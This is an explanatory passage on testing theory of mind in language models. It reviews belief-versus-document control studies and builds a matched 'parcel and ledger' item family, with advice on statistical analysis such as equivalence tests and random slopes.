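The most direct comparison comes from an undergraduate thesis, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026), which examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. The same heads affected the answer whether the outdated content was an agent's belief or a photograph. Other heads, in later layers, retrieved the answer word. Sahin suggests that models solve false-belief problems with a general mechanism for detecting when a representation does not match reality.

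The result is evidence against a mechanism that works only for minds. It is weaker evidence that the heads detect false representations, because a photograph correctly records an earlier scene. Heads that tracked where an object used to be would help with both belief and photograph items. Sahin's abstract describes a change from belief to photograph but no separate change of verb.

Other researchers have borrowed a method from brain imaging. They give a model stories about beliefs and stories about photographs, and pick out the units (single entries in the activation lists) whose values differ most between the two. They then set those units to zero and test which of the model's abilities get worse.

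*On Emergent Social World Models* reports this for 20 models, with 100 new stories of each type. The target stories were about beliefs and desires, and the controls included stories about outdated documents and descriptions of people. Switching off the units this comparison picked out, at most 1% of a model's total, lowered its scores on theory-of-mind tests more than switching off the same number of unresponsive units. But it had a similar effect on entity tracking, the ability to follow which object is where as things change. This may be because Tom's keys change place and the bus schedule doesn't, so the comparison could have picked out units that follow moving objects.

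*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) used 10 belief and 10 photograph stories from the brain-imaging set by Dodell-Feder and colleagues to select units that responded more to the belief stories. In 11 language models, switching off these units did no more damage on three false-belief tests than switching off random ones. Units that responded more to hard arithmetic than to easy arithmetic mattered more for the false-belief tests than the belief-story units did. *The LLM Language Network* (2024) used the same general method and found specialisation for social inference in only four of its models. Ten stories of each kind may be too few to identify the right units, so these results don't show that models lack such units.

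*Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting* compared models' answers instead of their activations. Across four OpenAI models, accuracy on the photograph stories rose with each newer model, while accuracy on the belief stories fell over the first three and then rose to nearly 80% with GPT-4. This apparent dissociation may have arisen because the belief stories needed more inference than the photograph stories. Eight new stories that required inference without asking about beliefs produced the same fall and rise. GPT-3.5-Turbo's low score also came largely from answers saying that the story didn't give enough information.

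GPT-4's errors came almost entirely from four of the 16 belief stories, on which its accuracy averaged 16%. In one of those four, Jill orders a latte and the cashier makes a mocha by mistake. If GPT-4 had answered the other 12 stories perfectly, its overall accuracy would have been 79%, about what Moghaddam and Honey observed. The researchers ran every story 20 times, but that doesn't make up for having so few stories.

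None of these experiments is reported to have used the same set of reporting verbs for both people and documents. In the 2023 questions, for example, people "assume", "think" and "believe", while photographs and maps mostly "show" things.

### When every answer is correct

Stronger models now make few errors on short stories. In tests by Steele and colleagues, GPT-4.1 and other large models made no mistakes in tracking eight objects, each with a real and a painted colour. When the models had to derive the painted colours from a rule, the large ones still scored 90% to 100%, while a model with 8 billion parameters scored 31%. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reports that models trained to reason step by step also cope better when researchers reword a story or alter its details.

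Researchers call the resulting loss of information a ceiling effect. In this invented example, a model answers both items correctly.

| Item | Probability of the right answer | Probability of the alternative | Correct? | Log-odds score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.96 | 0.03 | Yes | 5 |
| Document | 0.64 | 0.16 | Yes | 2 |

Accuracy is 100% for both sources, because it records only which answer came first, but the log-odds scores differ by 3 points.

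The same problem can affect swapping experiments. Steele and colleagues report that the donor's colour never appeared in the routed answers, but it could in principle have come a close second every time. They checked the probabilities and found that the colour the router selected had a probability of about 0.99, while the donor's colour stayed below 0.08, so it was never a close second.

Graded scores are harder to obtain from the strongest models. Answer probabilities aren't available for many of them. A reasoning model may also write "Anna missed the move, so she thinks the cup is blue" before it answers, which makes "blue" almost certain however hard the inference was. A researcher can read the probabilities before the model reasons, but this measures what it can do without reasoning. Longer stories with more objects and inferences can bring accuracy back below 100%, but they have to make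 the belief and document items harder by the same amount.

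## Building and analysing a matched set of items

The surest way to keep belief and document items equally hard is to write them as one story and change one property at a time. The resulting set is an item family. In the family below, a clerk either tells a colleague, Mara, that a parcel is in locker 3 or types this into a ledger. A machine then moves the parcel to locker 5 or leaves it where it is. If the parcel moves, Mara does not find out and the ledger is not updated.

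### The parcel story

| Part of the story | Person | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | A clerk works with Mara and keeps a ledger. The office uses lockers 3 and 5. | The same |
| Message | The clerk tells Mara, "The parcel is in locker 3." The clerk goes home. | The clerk types in the ledger, "The parcel is in locker 3." The clerk goes home. |
| Event, false item | A machine moves the parcel to locker 5. | The same |
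| Event, true item | A machine moves a suitcase to locker 5. | The same |
| News | Mara gets no update. | The ledger gets no update. |
| Ending | Lockers 3 and 5 are both shut. | The same |
| Shared frame | According to Mara, the parcel is in locker | According to the ledger, the parcel is in locker |
| Shared verb | Mara says the parcel is in locker | The ledger says the parcel is in locker |
| Usual verbs | Mara thinks the parcel is in locker | The ledger shows the parcel is in locker |

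Two sources, two events and three test sentences make 12 versions. The suitcase moves in the true item, so a reader can't tell the items apart by whether something moved. Gandhi and colleagues used a similar control, in which a musician starts playing while Noor makes her latte, and the milk stays the same.

The right answer in all 12 versions is 3, so a model could score perfectly by copying the clerk's number. Changing "no update" to "an update" in the false item prevents this. The source has then received the update, so the right answer becomes 5.

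Two more versions separate agency from the words that usually go with it. In one, Mara watches the machine move the parcel to locker 5. When a caller asks about the ledger, she reads out, "The parcel is in locker 3." The test sentence begins "According to the words Mara reads out" or "According to the words in the ledger", and the answer to both is 3. Only the first mentions a person, and neither is about a belief. A third test sentence, "Mara thinks the parcel is in locker", checks that readers know she doesn't believe what she read out.

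In the other version, the ledger updates itself. The story adds: "The ledger checks the lockers every hour and corrects its own entries. Tonight its link is down." The comparison story adds: "The clerk checks the lockers every hour and corrects the ledger's entries. Tonight the clerk is away." Both additions have 17 words and explain why the ledger is out of date, but only the first ledger can detect a change.

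### How much a few words can change

The comparison story needs its own 17 words because a short addition can affect a model's answers more than the type of source does. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues changed a story a few words at a time. In the story, a see-through container holds ice cream but is labelled "jam". Anna reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to say which of the two she loves eating. The right answer is ice cream, because she can see it. The table shows the accuracy of a 2023 version of GPT-4 on 14 such stories, each run 20 times.

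| Change to the story | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 20% |
| The story adds that anyone can see inside | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 90% |
| She recognises what the label says instead | 27% |
| She visualises what is inside | 56% |

Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 often failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises its contents. The last two rows rule out simpler explanations for most of the improvement. Recognising the label adds a sentence of about the same length, and visualising the contents adds a mental verb, but each helped only somewhat, and not nearly as much. Adding such a sentence only to the belief items could still create a dissociation of 7 to 36 percentage points without telling the model what Anna recognised.

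Slightly different additions can also give different results. Gandhi and colleagues report that GPT-4 made fewer errors on such stories when they added that the character can see through the object, but Pi and colleagues found no difference when they added that anyone can see inside. The two groups used different versions of GPT-4, and only the first addition names the character.

Newer models cope better with small changes to a story. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories using seven kinds of small change and tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini on them. With reasoning switched on, the models answered most of them correctly but nearly always failed on two kinds of change. In one failed story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. The models answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues count this as wrong and suggest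 that a reader has to picture the scene, presumably because Adu would see the flower on coming back. The parcel story avoids this problem by ending with both lockers shut.

A model that fails an altered story doesn't necessarily reason poorly about minds. Hu and colleagues point out that people also do worse when the container is transparent, and that added text can mislead a reader. If a story mentions that Sam can't smell what is in a bag, readers may wonder why the writer included this and then give the label more weight. Words such as "yet" and "confusingly" also suggest that someone is about to make a mistake. "Mara gets no update" may have a similar effect, so the ledger story needs the same sentence.

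### The checks, in order

The order matters because the first four checks can change the wording, which affects phrase frequency and length. Readers should rate only the finished text.

1. Both sources hold the same claim in the present tense. The clerk's words are "The parcel is in locker 3" in both stories, so the claim becomes false in both when the parcel moves.
2. The claim arrives by the same route. The clerk supplies it, and neither Mara nor the ledger detects the parcel directly. Mara still has to trust the clerk, so some readers should also answer the question "Does Mara believe the clerk?"
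3. Each locker appears three times. Half the versions open with "lockers 5 and 3", half end that way, and half exchange the two numbers throughout. This turns the 12 versions into 96. Steele and colleagues similarly varied whether reality or the painting came first, to check that a model wasn't relying on position.
4. Both stories have two people. Mara appears in the opening of the ledger story even though nothing depends on her.
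5. The phrases are about equally predictable. The designer measures the surprisal of "According to Mara" and "According to the ledger" at the end of the finished story, using the model under test.
6. The stories are equally long. The Mara story is four words shorter. Calling her "the porter" and writing "The clerk says to the porter" makes the word counts equal, and "porter" and "ledger" have the same number of letters.
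7. Readers rate how hard the story is to follow and how far the source seems to have a mind. The difficulty ratings should be similar, but the mind ratings should differ, with Mara well above the ledger and the self-updating ledger perhaps in between.
8. Readers and models also complete "In fact, the parcel is in locker". If they do worse on this for one source, they may have had trouble with the story before they came to the source's content.

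Readers should rate the difficulty of each story before they see the test sentence. If beliefs are easier to think about than documents, the question about Mara will seem easier than the one about the ledger. A designer who rewrote the stories until the two questions felt equally hard would remove the effect under study.

Many researchers check whether items match by running a significance test and accepting any p-value above 0.05. In *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, Sassenhagen and Alday (2016) surveyed one journal on language and the brain and found 86 articles that described known properties of their materials or participants. Of these, 58 reported significance tests of these properties, and 47 of the 58 treated a non-significant result as proof of matching.

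A nonsignificant t-test is weak evidence that two types of item are matched. With 20 items of each type, the test would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about two times in three. Researchers also need to know how much their items differ and whether that difference affects the answers, but the test concerns a wider population of items that nobody will use. Sassenhagen and Alday recommend reporting the size of the differences, matching the items reasonably well, and including the remaining differences in the analysis.

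For the parcel family and others like it, a researcher could calculate the gap in surprisal between the two sources in each story and use it to predict the gap in scores. The regression then estimates the score gap for a story with equal surprisal. But if the ledger phrase is 8 to 12 bits more surprising in every story, that estimate extrapolates well beyond the data. The regression therefore helps only if the items are already similar in surprisal.

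### From one story to many

All 96 versions are still about one parcel, and results from one story may reveal little about another, as Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) show in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. In one of their stories, a character chooses between a nearby box of fruit and a basket about 50 steps away. In the other, the character chooses between a film starting in 5 minutes and one starting in 90. Every combination of beliefs, likes and contents in the fruit story has an exact counterpart in the film story.

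GPT-4o considered 243 combinations in each story. If it had treated the stories alike, its probabilities in one would have closely predicted those in the other. The correlation was 0.78 when it inferred beliefs but only 0.48 when it predicted actions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these correlations may not apply to newer models.

A template can produce many stories. The parcel template has slots for the sender of a message, the person or document that receives it, an object, two places and whatever moves the object. In another story, a gardener could tell Ines, or write on a board, that a rake is in shed 1. Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4 write one sentence for each slot in their own template, then combined the sentences into 25 versions of each of 200 stories, so the versions of a story differed only where the researchers intended.

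Templates also produce mistakes. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that about 3% of their items contained common-sense errors, and de Haan and colleagues used results from a corrected version after another team found further problems. The dataset *mental spaces*, which contains items like those in Steele and colleagues' experiments, lists the controls applied to each item, such as random clause order, so items that lack a control are easy to leave out. But its template combines nouns and colours freely, producing sentences such as "In reality, the girl is green." A person should read every story before the experiment starts.

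### Invented scores for people and a model

Suppose 20 such families give the averages below. The human scores are percentages of correct answers, and the model scores are log-odds. The source difference is the agent average minus the document average, and D is calculated as before.

| | Agent false | Agent true | Document false | Document true | Source difference | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
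| People, "according to" | 90 | 95 | 86 | 95 | 2.0 | 4 |
| People, "says" | 89 | 95 | 86 | 96 | 1.0 | 4 |
| People, "thinks" / "shows" | 92 | 94 | 85 | 96 | 2.5 | 9 |
| Model, "according to" | 2.1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Model, "says" | 2.3 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Model, "thinks" / "shows" | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

A study that used only the usual verbs would find a dissociation in both people and the model, but the results with shared wording suggest different explanations for the two. When the wording is shared, the model's D falls from 2.0 to 0.1, so nearly all of its dissociation depends on the verbs. People's D falls from 9 to 4 and is the same with "according to" and "says", so something other than the usual verbs probably contributes to their dissociation.

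With "thinks" and "shows", the model's score for Mara is 1.2 points higher than for the ledger on false items and 0.8 points lower on true ones. These differences nearly cancel when averaged, so the source difference would not have shown the model's response to the verbs.

Accuracy needs an additional check, because a model that always answers 3 would get all these items right. Gandhi and colleagues counted a false-belief answer as correct only if the model also got the matching true-belief item right. On their hardest question, with no initial belief stated, GPT-4 got 53% of the false-belief items right but got both items right in only 40% of pairs. In the parcel family, a model should get credit for a "no update" item only if it also answers 5 when the source gets the update.

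The added versions help explain the human result. If people are right 86% of the time about both the words Mara reads out and the words in the ledger, mentioning a person makes no difference. If they are right 89% of the time about the self-updating ledger and 86% about its comparison, the ability to detect changes may matter more than being human. But people could also have remembered the entry better because the story said the ledger normally corrects itself.

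### Letting the effect vary by story

The averages don't show whether the result would hold for new stories. For the model, the simplest way to check this is to average over the orders and locker numbers, calculate one D per story, and treat the 20 values as the sample. In this example, the standard deviation of D across stories is 0.8 with "according to", 0.9 with "says" and 1.2 with the usual verbs.

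Answers vary by person as well as by story. A mixed-effects model can estimate both kinds of variation, but it needs a random slope for the combination of source and truth so that D itself can vary. Without that slope, the analysis treats repeated answers to the same few stories as independent evidence.

Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, simulated tests of whether an effect like D differs between two groups. The true difference was zero, so a test at the 5% level should have found one about 5% of the time. With 16 observations per condition, an analysis that let each factor's effect vary, but not the effect of their combination, found a difference 24% of the time. Letting the combination's effect vary too reduced this to 6%.

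Trott and colleagues let the effect of what the character had seen vary by item and corrected for testing 41 models. The parcel study also involves multiple tests, though fewer, because three frames and two groups give six values of D. The researcher should name the main test in advance. The "according to" frame is a good choice because its wording is the same for both sources.

The usual verbs also need a direct comparison with "according to". The researcher can subtract one D from the other within each story and test the 20 differences, which average 1.9, in the same way.

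### When the result is close to zero

With "according to", the model's average D is 0.1, with a standard error of 0.18, so it doesn't differ significantly from zero. This doesn't show that the effect is absent or small, since an experiment with few stories could easily miss a large one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in a psychology journal. In almost all of them, the claim was based only on a non-significant result.

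A researcher can instead test whether the effect is smaller than a stated size. Suppose the researcher decides in advance that a D within 0.5 of zero is too small to matter. On the log-odds scale, half a point multiplies the odds by about 1.65. The researcher then tests whether D is reliably above −0.5 and, separately, whether it is reliably below 0.5. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for D lies entirely between −0.5 and 0.5.

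| Frame | D | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "according to" | 0.1 | −0.27 to 0.47 | −0.21 to 0.41 | Smaller than 0.5 |
| "says" | 0.2 | −0.22 to 0.62 | −0.15 to 0.55 | Undecided |
| "thinks" / "shows" | 2.0 | 1.44 to 2.56 | 1.54 to 2.46 | A large difference |

Neither of the first two results is significant, but only the "according to" result is evidence that D is small. With 8 stories instead of 20 and the same variation, its 90% interval would have run from −0.44 to 0.64, leaving it undecided too. An effect can also differ reliably from zero and still fall within the limits, in which case it exists but is too small to matter by the chosen standard.

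The limits are hard to choose. Lakens suggests basing them on theory where possible, and otherwise on the smallest effect the researcher has the resources to detect. For people's accuracy, a limit of 3 percentage points would be below every value of D in the note experiments by Cohen and colleagues. No comparable experiments exist for log-odds scores, so the half-point limit is a judgment.

Under the approximation Lakens gives, a study needs about 22 stories to have an 80% chance of showing that D is within half a point of zero, assuming D is truly zero and varies across stories as much as in this example. Halving the limit to a quarter of a point would require about 88 stories. With 12 stories, the number of scenarios in Trott and colleagues' set, researchers could expect to rule out only effects larger than about 0.7 points.

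### What each pattern would support

Even a precise result can have more than one explanation. The table lists the main patterns that the parcel set could produce.

| Result | What it supports | What could still imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Source difference and D are both close to zero in every frame, by the test above | People or the model handle the two sources about equally well in these stories | Copying the clerk's number for both, or a bias that cancels a real effect |
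| D appears only with "thinks" and "shows" | The verbs cause the dissociation | The shared frames led readers to recall the clerk's message instead of Mara's belief, which hid a real effect |
| D is similar in all three frames | Falsity affects agents and documents differently | Scores on true items are too near the maximum to show an advantage |
| The source difference appears in every frame and D is close to zero | A general advantage for agents | "Mara" is easier to read or remember than "the ledger" |
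| The words Mara reads out score like her belief, and above the ledger | Mentioning a person is enough | Readers assume she believes what she reads |
| The self-updating ledger scores like Mara, and above its comparison | Detecting and correcting matter more than being human | The extra sentences draw attention to the ledger's entry |
| Two or three stories produce the whole effect | Nothing about agents in general | An odd word or an unlikely location in those stories |

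Some of these alternatives are easy to test. If "the porter" gives the same result as "Mara", the length of the phrase is not the cause. If a model answers 5 whenever the source gets an update, it isn't just copying the clerk's number. It is harder to rule out that two effects cancel, because that would require measuring the bias separately.

### Controls that work against each other

No version of the parcel story can satisfy every check. "According to Mara" is neutral between people and documents, but a reader can take it to mean what Mara would repeat from the clerk's message. "Mara thinks" clearly asks about a belief, but the same wording doesn't work for a ledger. Adding "Mara believes the clerk" would make the belief clear in any frame, and having Mara walk to a locker would show her acting on it, but neither addition has a good counterpart for the ledger.

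Matching the number of people involves a similar compromise. Including Mara in the ledger story gives both stories the same number of people, but it also distracts the reader with a second possible source. Without her, only the belief story has a colleague.

Harder stories prevent perfect scores, but their extra lockers and messages also test memory. Hu and colleagues recommend identifying such demands and testing them separately. The question about the parcel's real location is one such test. A model that can't answer it in a story with six lockers has trouble keeping track of the story, regardless of how it answers questions about Mara. Hu and colleagues also recommend measuring how well people do instead of assuming they make no mistakes.

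Because of these conflicts, several imperfect comparisons are more informative than one designed to control everything. Each of the three frames has a different weakness, so if D is about the same in all of them, no single weakness can easily explain the result. With only one frame, the result could depend on the expression, as it did in the tests by Nguyen and Salim.

Additional comparisons help less when they share a weakness. All three frames follow the same story, in which Mara has a name and the ledger doesn't. If readers pay more attention to named characters, that alone could make D similar in every frame. Calling Mara "the porter" removes her name, but she is still a person. Some families should therefore also use a different kind of document, such as a sign or a scanner, and others should have Mara see the parcel herself.
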